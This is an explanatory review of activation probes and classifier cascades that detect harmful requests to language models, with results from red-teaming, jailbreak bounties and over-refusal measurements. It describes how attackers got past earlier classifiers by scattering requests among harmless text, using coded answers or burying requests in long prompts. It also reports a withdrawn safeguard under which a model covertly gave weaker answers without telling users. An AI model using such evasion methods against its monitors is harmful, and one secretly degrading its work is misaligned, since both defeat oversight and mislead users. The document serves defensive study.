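The best evidence that detectors recognise harm, and not only familiar wording, comes from Llorente-Saguer, who removed the final punctuation and fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The average AUROC across 12 small models was 0.982 on a test set that also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, which were not used for fitting.

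Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models in which other people had removed the refusal direction. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so the probes were detecting more than whether the model was about to refuse.

But Schwarz's main detector was an adaptation of this method. It passed on broad datasets and failed on matched pairs, so the disagreement between the two studies is mostly about which harmless texts a detector should be able to recognise. Detectors with AUROCs near 1 can also differ greatly at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate, Llorente-Saguer's best direction caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the plain difference in means caught 70.6%, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.007.

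The method found more than one harm direction. One came from the activations at the last token, and another from the highest value of each activation component across all tokens. The two were about 73° apart, and both separated the test prompts well.

Shah and colleagues found that steering the model's activations along the main direction shared by their 55 harm probes, or removing that direction, reduced harmful answers with little loss of usefulness. A refusal direction could have the same effect, so showing that this one represents harm would take something like the reply inversion test.

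### Harm or the model's own decision?

A detector that handles new wording may still be responding to the model's refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models with 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful requests used slang, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks, among other things. Some of the harmless ones sounded alarming, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay.

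To compare the detectors, they set each one's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.62 | 23% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 32% |
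| Sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, last prompt token | 0.78 | 44% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |

Zhao and colleagues had found that the detector Latent Guard outperformed Llama Guard 3 on persuasive requests. Here Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard in every model, including on those requests. The linear probe did about as well as a classifier trained on the same 4,000 examples but using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate small model computes from the text. The activations therefore gave little overall advantage, but they helped with persuasive wording, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher.

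Latent Guard detected the most harm at the last prompt token, but its score there followed the model's decision to refuse or answer. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depended only on the prompt couldn't follow both models' decisions. On their measure of how closely a score follows each model's own refusals, where 0 means no link, Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45.

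A detector that tracks refusal is still useful because it can detect when the model nearly refused. But it will tend to miss harmful requests that the model answers without coming close to refusing, which is where an independent check matters most.

### Which remedies help?

More varied training data helps, but it's hard to say how much because Schwarz changed the detection method at the same time. Schwarz tested two alternative detectors on three of the models, using 3,008 reference requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. One, a difference in means that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary anyway, reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With thresholds set in advance, the two detectors caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13 to 26% of their harmless partners. On the other sets of pairs, they caught 56 to 91% of the harmful requests.

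*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) better isolates the effect of variety in training data. Adding deployment and vendor data improved all three probes on new records from those sources, even though the mixed training set was slightly smaller. The result doesn't show how the probes would perform on a source absent from training.

Training examples have to cover the relevant kinds of harm, because adding more examples of one kind won't make up for missing the others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect replies that could injure someone. When a description of the test conversations guided the data generation, probes trained on 80 synthetic examples did nearly as well as probes trained on 590. But probes trained on one kind of harmful reply typically had an AUROC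 of 0.86 on other kinds, and only 0.75 when the examples were real.

Correcting for the data's imbalances was less successful. Fomin tried reweighting examples, balancing the classes and removing directions that identify the dataset, but none of these closed the gap on new sources.

Training on hard negatives, which are harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones, improves probes considerably. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs themselves, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The probes also transferred well to two other sets of pairs, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982. But a classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs reached 0.955, which shows that pairs that look alike to a reader can still contain words that reveal the label. Adding the activations to the word counts gave no measurable improvement.

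Training on hard negatives can also shift false alarms to other kinds of harmless request. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on thousands of examples, including harmless requests that sound alarming, and these probes became much better at letting such requests through. But at the threshold that suited them, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the model refused 4%.

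Finer concepts, such as GAVEL's elements, don't remove the need for controls either, because each one needs its own hard negatives.

A probe that reads the reply as well as the prompt can be tested with the request held constant. In three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harm, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that responds only to the prompt's topic would score at chance. Probes trained on the test distributions reached an average AUROC of at least 0.984. The two replies still differ in wording, so a word-count baseline is needed here too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also applies probes to the model's output and averages their scores over consecutive tokens, which makes a single alarming word less likely to trigger a block.

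Another remedy is to ask the model to classify the input just before the probe reads the activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction to label the input as malicious or benign. This raised the average AUROC on left-out datasets by about 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B. An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well. David and Fomin therefore claim only that the request to classify makes the activations easier to separate, not that the probe detects harmfulness.

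### What a detector has to show

A harm detector's output should change when the harm changes, but not when only the wording changes. Testing this requires examples in which topic, phrasing, length and source don't predict the label, such as the crossed rules and scenarios that Sadhu and colleagues used for compliance. The privacy probes got their perfect scores on templated pairs, which don't meet this standard.

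The detector should also clearly outperform classifiers based on word counts or sentence embeddings and trained on the same examples. This can be difficult. When Sadhu and colleagues held out each of eleven compliance and safety datasets in turn, their activation probe and a word-count classifier had the same mean AUROC, 0.728.

Detectors should be tested on data from new sources, with the threshold fixed in advance and false alarms counted on harmless requests about the same topics. The test data should also match the conditions of use, including long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with these. Detectors can also fail when people deliberately try to evade them, which ordinary test sets don't measure.

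To test whether the model itself uses the concept of harm, researchers can check whether changing its activations along the detector's direction alters its judgements of harm more than a random change of the same size does, and leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

None of the probes described here has passed all of these tests. A probe that has passed only some can still be useful on traffic that resembles its training data, but it should have a narrower name, such as "a detector of requests like those in AdvBench".

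## How do AI companies use activation detectors in deployed models?

A probe that often mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones can still be useful if its flag only leads to a closer check. In a cascade, a detector that needs little compute checks everything and passes only some cases to one that needs more. Cascades appeal to companies because refusal training doesn't stop every attack, and having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because the main model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind), both from January 2026, describe the two best-documented systems.

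### From a written policy to labelled examples

Anthropic's system starts with a constitution, a document that lists in plain language which content is allowed and which is forbidden. This constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is separate from Anthropic's constitution about Claude's values. For example, it might allow questions about storing household chemicals safely and forbid instructions for making a nerve agent.

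Language models then write synthetic conversations that fit the allowed and forbidden entries, a method that Sharma and others at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Each exchange (a prompt and the model's answer) gets one label for the whole text. For the probe, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, though the original labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the examples didn't improve the probe.

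The 2025 system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past it by scattering a request among harmless material or by having the model answer in coded language. Such answers can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

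Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is still writing. Red-teamers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. Anthropic used the probe to reduce that cost.

### Judging an unfinished answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, so the user sees each token shortly after the model writes it. A detector that waits for the end would be too late. The probe therefore computes a score at every token t,

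z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t joins the token's activations from all the model's layers into one long list. This creates two difficulties. A long answer gets thousands of checks, and a single flag is enough to interrupt it. And the training label describes the whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs.

To deal with stray high scores, the researchers averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

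z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose one token scores 20 and the 15 before it score −2 each. The average is (20 − 30)/16, or about −0.6, which doesn't cross a threshold of zero. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 would cross it. The deployed system instead uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

For the harmless openings, they changed the loss. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the first paragraph of an answer that later turns harmful. If the same opening also appears in harmless exchanges, the probe learns to hedge at 50%. Anthropic's loss instead gives each position the weight

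a_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

so positions where the probe already suspects harm count most. Take an exchange with just two positions, whose averaged scores are −4 and 3. The weights are about 0.001 and 0.999.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 1.53 | 3.05 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the start now adds almost nothing to the loss, because the probe detected the harm later. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would have cut off the answer, and the loss doubles.

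The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. This is a fairer test than randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets, as many academic studies do. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Each of the two training changes helped on its own, and using both worked best. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

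The probe nearly matched a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and this classifier also made less similar errors than two text classifiers did, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

### Anthropic's cascade

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides whether to block:

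final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the threshold for blocking is zero. If the classifier gives it −6, the final score is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, and the answer continues. If the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.3, and the system blocks the answer. The probe's score still counts toward the final score, but it can't block anything before the classifier has scored the exchange.

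Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, measuring its decisions alongside the live service. Of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 and the full system flagged five. Because the probe escalates exchanges instead of blocking them, it can pick out far more than a detector that blocks directly.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
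|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is less of an advance. The researchers compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and others reported, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems, which had no probe, refused less than the new one. The 0.05% is also not a false positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful.

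### How much the red-teaming shows

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. No strategy got answers to all eight with even half the detail an undefended model would give. One got more than five answers at that level, which the researchers count as a serious vulnerability, and it took 30 hours to find.

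The system with the probe had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities in the table, one in about 198,000 attempts, but that rate is based on a single event. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would produce between three and four on average, and if vulnerabilities turned up at random, one or none would still occur about 12% of the time. The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made the system cheaper to run.

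A bounty programme also doesn't include every capable attacker. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The researchers add that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and even a perfect classifier can't prevent those.

### Short harmful passages in long prompts

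Google DeepMind researchers built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because security professionals make much the same requests as attackers. The probes use only activations from the prompt, taken from a single layer in the middle of the model.

Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, enough for several codebases. Researchers hid harmful requests in such long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, because the scores of the harmless tokens outweighed those of the harmful passage.

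The remedy, called MultiMax, keeps the highest scores instead of averaging. A small network first transforms each token's activation into a list of numbers y_j. Several "heads", each with its own list of weights v_h, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Suppose there are two heads and a prompt contains only three sorts of token.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
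|---|---|---|---|
| Any token of harmless code | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| First telling token | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second telling token | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With two harmless tokens and both telling ones, the average sum is (−6 + 8)/4 = 0.5, which is above a threshold of zero. With 998 harmless tokens, the average falls to about −3, so an averaging probe misses the attack. MultiMax gives 4 + 3 = 7 in both cases.

Taking the maximum instead makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because extra tokens can only raise the score. The basic MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. As a compromise, the researchers prefer a probe that computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This keeps harmless passages from diluting the score of a harmful one and reduces the effect of a single odd token. Anthropic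 averages over 16 tokens for similar reasons.

The table compares four of the probes with two language models instructed to look for attacks. An attention probe uses learned weights to set how much each token counts. The "disguised" attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
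|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

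The weighted error also includes results for multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and harmless security questions. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The probes come close to Flash and Pro on this measure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. According to the paper's text, one variant of the preferred probe beats every language model, but the paper's table lists that variant's error as 2.5%, which is better than only the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

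The preferred probe handled long prompts although it was trained only on short ones. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training was 22 times more expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting them, was also used to try about 2,500 probe designs. It independently found designs similar to MultiMax, and its best design had about the same weighted error as the preferred probe.

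### Two thresholds instead of one

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at most τ₁, accept the prompt.
- If the score lies between τ₁ and τ₂, let a language model decide.
- If the score is at least τ₂, treat the prompt as an attack.

With thresholds of −1 and 4, for example, a prompt that scores 2 goes to the language model, while one that scores 5 is classified as an attack based on the probe's score alone. Anthropic's system never does this. Google DeepMind's design avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but the upper threshold has to be high enough that the probe is almost never wrong above it.

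When the preferred probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either detector alone. This kind of cascade could have a lower weighted error than Flash alone at as little as a fiftieth of the cost. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the margins of error overlap for most settings and the researchers made the comparison by trying many thresholds on the test data.

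Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, and the researchers write that their findings informed this deployment. They also state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The preferred probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks. Those attacks were not fully adaptive, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt.

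### Probes in the Claude models of 2026

Anthropic extended its cascade from weapons to cybersecurity when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricted to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse and escalates anything suspicious to a language-model classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block it.

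After a block in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. By default, developers who connect to the model directly receive a refusal with a reason, but they can choose to have another model answer.

The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model could do a good deal of work first, though some of the early steps may have been harmless.

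Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards gave mixed results. A public bounty received about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. It was given similar defences, including a probe retrained on that model's activations. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. The UK government's AI Security Institute got answers to single cyberattack questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes obtained several harmful steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long attack.

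False alarms were a larger problem on Fable 5 than on Sonnet 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Some of the tasks may involve security work that the policy is meant to stop. In a separate test of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused only 0.01%, so short questions like these are a poor way to estimate how often the safeguards interrupt programmers.

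Anthropic kept adjusting the safeguards after the launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use a jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives but still barred dual-use work such as virology.

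Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages, but with a probe that escalates anything "cyber related" instead of anything suspicious. If the wording reflects a change in the system, the probe is now closer to a topic filter, and more of the judgement happens in the second stage. Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive programming than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

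OpenAI has also used a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute to examine the conversations that do. OpenAI calls the first stage a "topical classifier model", which suggests that it is a separate program that reads text, not a probe on the main model's activations.

### What the deployed rule consists of

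A deployed probe is formally a rule to escalate or block when the score exceeds a threshold. Anyone at the company can read and debate the policy in the constitution, but the probe contains only weights, none of which corresponds to a sentence in that policy. A probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation has about 188,000 weights. In GAVEL's Boolean formulas, by contrast, a reader can see which elements trigger the action.

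Fable 5.1's policy on software flaws is easier to write down than to enforce. The model may look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which are what attackers usually have. To enforce this, Anthropic has to make its detectors respond differently to requests that share most of their vocabulary. Nobody can check the result by reading the weights, so Anthropic measured how often the safeguards blocked samples of each kind of request.

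A new model needs a new probe even if the policy stays the same, because its activations differ. Developers can reuse the written constitution and the examples. For the bounty, Anthropic used the same data to train the probe for Opus 4.8.

### A brief plan to steer

Fable 5 launched with a different kind of safeguard for requests to help build frontier language models, such as by designing the systems that train them. According to a passage since removed from the system card and quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively instead of handing them to another model, and would not tell the user. It would do this through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

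The passage lists steering vectors as one of three possible methods and doesn't establish that Anthropic used them on live traffic. The revised system card confirms only that the safeguard changed the model's capabilities while active. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, much as strong steering did in academic experiments. However, the card reports that the launched version didn't increase the model's apparent distress. Unlike the steering methods in research, the safeguard was meant to make the model's answers worse.

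Researchers and developers objected within hours, mainly because a user could receive a weakened answer without knowing it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the launch that Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model and the user is notified, as with the cybersecurity safeguard. Users who see that a request was blocked by mistake can report it or rephrase the request, but an answer weakened by mistake would look like an ordinary bad answer.

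## How do activation rules compare with refusal training and safety fine-tuning?

Companies put probes on models they have already trained to refuse harmful requests. That training changes the weights once, before release, while an activation rule acts every time the model runs. Some forms of safety training are much closer to activation rules than others.

### Refusals, preferences and costs

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers, then adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable.

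Preference training uses comparisons between answers. For example, an annotator might prefer a polite refusal to an answer that gives a stranger's home address. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), such choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If both answers get the same score, the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly.

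A single score has to balance helpfulness against harm. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, note that too much weight on harmlessness leads to over-refusal, while too much on helpfulness can let dangerous details through. Safe RLHF, which Dai and others introduced in 2023, separates the two. It learns a reward R for helpfulness and a cost C for harm, and maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit d. In practice, training maximises

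average R − λ (average C − d)

and raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a cautious one has a reward of 3 and a cost of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the detailed answer is worth more (3.5 against 2.75, leaving out the constant λd). With λ = 2, the cautious one wins by 2 to −1.

Safe RLHF limits a model's average harmfulness, and only during training, so a model that meets the limit could still occasionally give a very harmful answer. This kind of constraint inspired the Safety Polytope (SaP), but SaP applies its limits to the activation at every token.

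### Learning the policy text

None of these methods requires the model to know the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the policy and how to reason about it before answering. Yuan and colleagues give the main steps:

1. Add the relevant policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. Record the reasoning and answer that a reasoning model produces.
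3. Let a judge model that can read the policy discard unsafe answers.
4. Train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the original prompt, without the policy.

Reinforcement learning follows. The finished model has to recall the policy, since its prompt no longer contains it.

The quality of the training examples depends on the model that writes them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones, and the larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts.

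### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained its o3 model with deliberative alignment to either comply with a request or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two ways for the same information, the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

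Their alternative, safe completions, trains the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as safe alternatives. The table gives invented scores for the fireworks question.

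| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General safety advice and where to get training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same advice with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The last row shows that an answer that breaks the policy a little can earn more reward than one that obeys it, so this reward isn't a strict constraint. Under a rule with a threshold, the extra detail would be a violation.

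To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The scale favours safe completions, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives gets a higher one.

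Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, also preferred the safe-completion model. They rated 90% of its answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But on malicious prompts about illicit activity, it gave unsafe answers slightly more often, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

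GPT-5, the first product trained this way, also made mistakes that were less serious than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 is also stronger in other ways, so the training method may explain only part of this difference.

### Training that changes the activations

Circuit Breakers, introduced in 2024 by Andy Zou and others, combines the two approaches. It trains the weights, but its goal concerns activations. The method compares the activation h_old from the original model with the activation h_new from the model in training. For harmful text, the loss is

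[cos(h_old, h_new)]₊

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. For harmless text, the loss is the distance between them. Training therefore turns harmful activations away from their original direction and leaves harmless ones where they were.

In the toy model with safe and unsafe requests, the average unsafe activation was (6, 4). The loss depends on the activation's direction, so moving it to the perpendicular (−4, 6) would reduce the loss to zero, while shrinking it to (3, 2) wouldn't reduce the loss. After the move, the later layers would receive an activation that no longer leads to the harmful answer, and the model often writes nonsense instead.

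RepBending (2025) similarly builds the vector arithmetic of steering into the training loss. After training, the effects of both methods are entirely in the weights, with no threshold or separate detector.

### BarrierSteer against Circuit Breakers

Tran and colleagues compared Circuit Breakers with BarrierSteer, their method for pushing activations back across learned boundaries. They trained both on the same safe and unsafe examples.

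| Model | Measure | No defence | Circuit Breakers | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Nine attack methods | 51.19% | 30.19% | 0.83% |
| | Adaptive attack | 74.0% | 66.0% | 19.6% |
| | Over-refusal | 20.4% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Nine attack methods | 19.5% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| | Adaptive attack | 70.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 28.0% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Nine attack methods | 6.1% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
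| | Adaptive attack | 72.0% | 68.0% | 1.6% |
| | Over-refusal | 41.6% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Nine attack methods | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.7% |
| | Adaptive attack | 62.0% | 49.3% | 24.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 27.6% | 26.5% | 29.4% |

BarrierSteer stopped more attacks than Circuit Breakers on every model, and the two methods' over-refusal rates were within five percentage points of each other. On Gemma, however, they did about equally well against the adaptive attack. The three-point gap between them there is too small to show which did better, because BarrierSteer's result had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

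The Circuit Breakers baseline looks weak, since it had no effect on Qwen or Llama 2 under the nine standard attacks. Tran and colleagues also tested Self-Reminder, which only adds safety reminders before and after the user's prompt. It beat Circuit Breakers under those attacks on three of the four models, with attack success rates of 20.3% on Ministral and 9.1% on Qwen. If a few sentences in the prompt work better than a trained defence, the training may have used poor settings. However, Self-Reminder also raised Llama 2's over-refusal from 41.6% to 68%.

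Both defences were trained on data from the same nine attack methods used to test them. Only the adaptive attack was absent from the training data, and it succeeded against BarrierSteer between 19.6% and 53% of the time on every model except Llama 2.

### GAVEL against trained refusals

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL's Boolean rules with Circuit Breakers and RepBending on their nine kinds of misuse. The average AUROC was 0.68 for Circuit Breakers, 0.87 for RepBending and 0.99 for the rules.

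These numbers measure different things, because GAVEL detects misuse while the other two methods are meant to prevent it. The researchers used the trained models as detectors by asking them to repeat a harmful prompt, counting a refusal as a detection and a repetition as a miss. But whether a model repeats a scam dialogue might not show whether it would carry out the scam.

AUROC also puts the trained models at a disadvantage. GAVEL gives each dialogue a graded score, so it can rank dialogues well even if its threshold is poor. A refusal is a yes-or-no result, so the trained models' AUROC equals their balanced accuracy. Comparing all three by balanced accuracy is fairer and gives 0.69 for Circuit Breakers, 0.87 for RepBending and 0.96 for GAVEL.

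RepBending's entire shortfall comes from two of the nine categories. It caught 15% of the misuse in delusional conversations and 1% in election propaganda. In the other seven, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.97, about the same as GAVEL's overall.

The election result may not be a failure of safety training. GAVEL's rule flags any content about electoral politics that the model creates, and a model trained to avoid harm shouldn't be expected to refuse all such requests. Rozenfeld and colleagues say they used models supplied by each method's developers where they could, and they list Circuit Breakers and RepBending as needing no training. If those two models came from the developers, neither was trained on the policies it was supposed to enforce, while GAVEL's elements and rules were written for those policies. The comparison is good evidence that general safety training doesn't enforce a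 particular company's policy, but it doesn't show that rules work better than training on that same policy.

The most direct comparison comes from the privacy experiments, in which researchers trained and steered models towards the same goal. Three-axis steering slightly outperformed fine-tuning, but it badly damaged the model's everyday answers. In the study of photo locations, fine-tuning did better than steering on two of four models. This result is more credible than most because the researchers were reporting that fine-tuning beat a steering method they had developed themselves.

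Developers of activation methods made all of these comparisons, and they have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. They also used small open models, so their results show little about what a large company can achieve with training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the improvement.

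Part of that gain may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that older models do badly on its fixed jailbreak tests because the prompts were designed to break those models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

### Changing the policy

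Rules have a clear advantage when a policy changes often. With GAVEL, an operator can edit a formula and apply it at once, provided the detector already recognises the necessary elements. Changing what a model has learned requires new examples, another training run and new tests of everything else the model does. With deliberative alignment, developers can produce the examples more easily by editing the policy text and regenerating them, but they still have to retrain the model.

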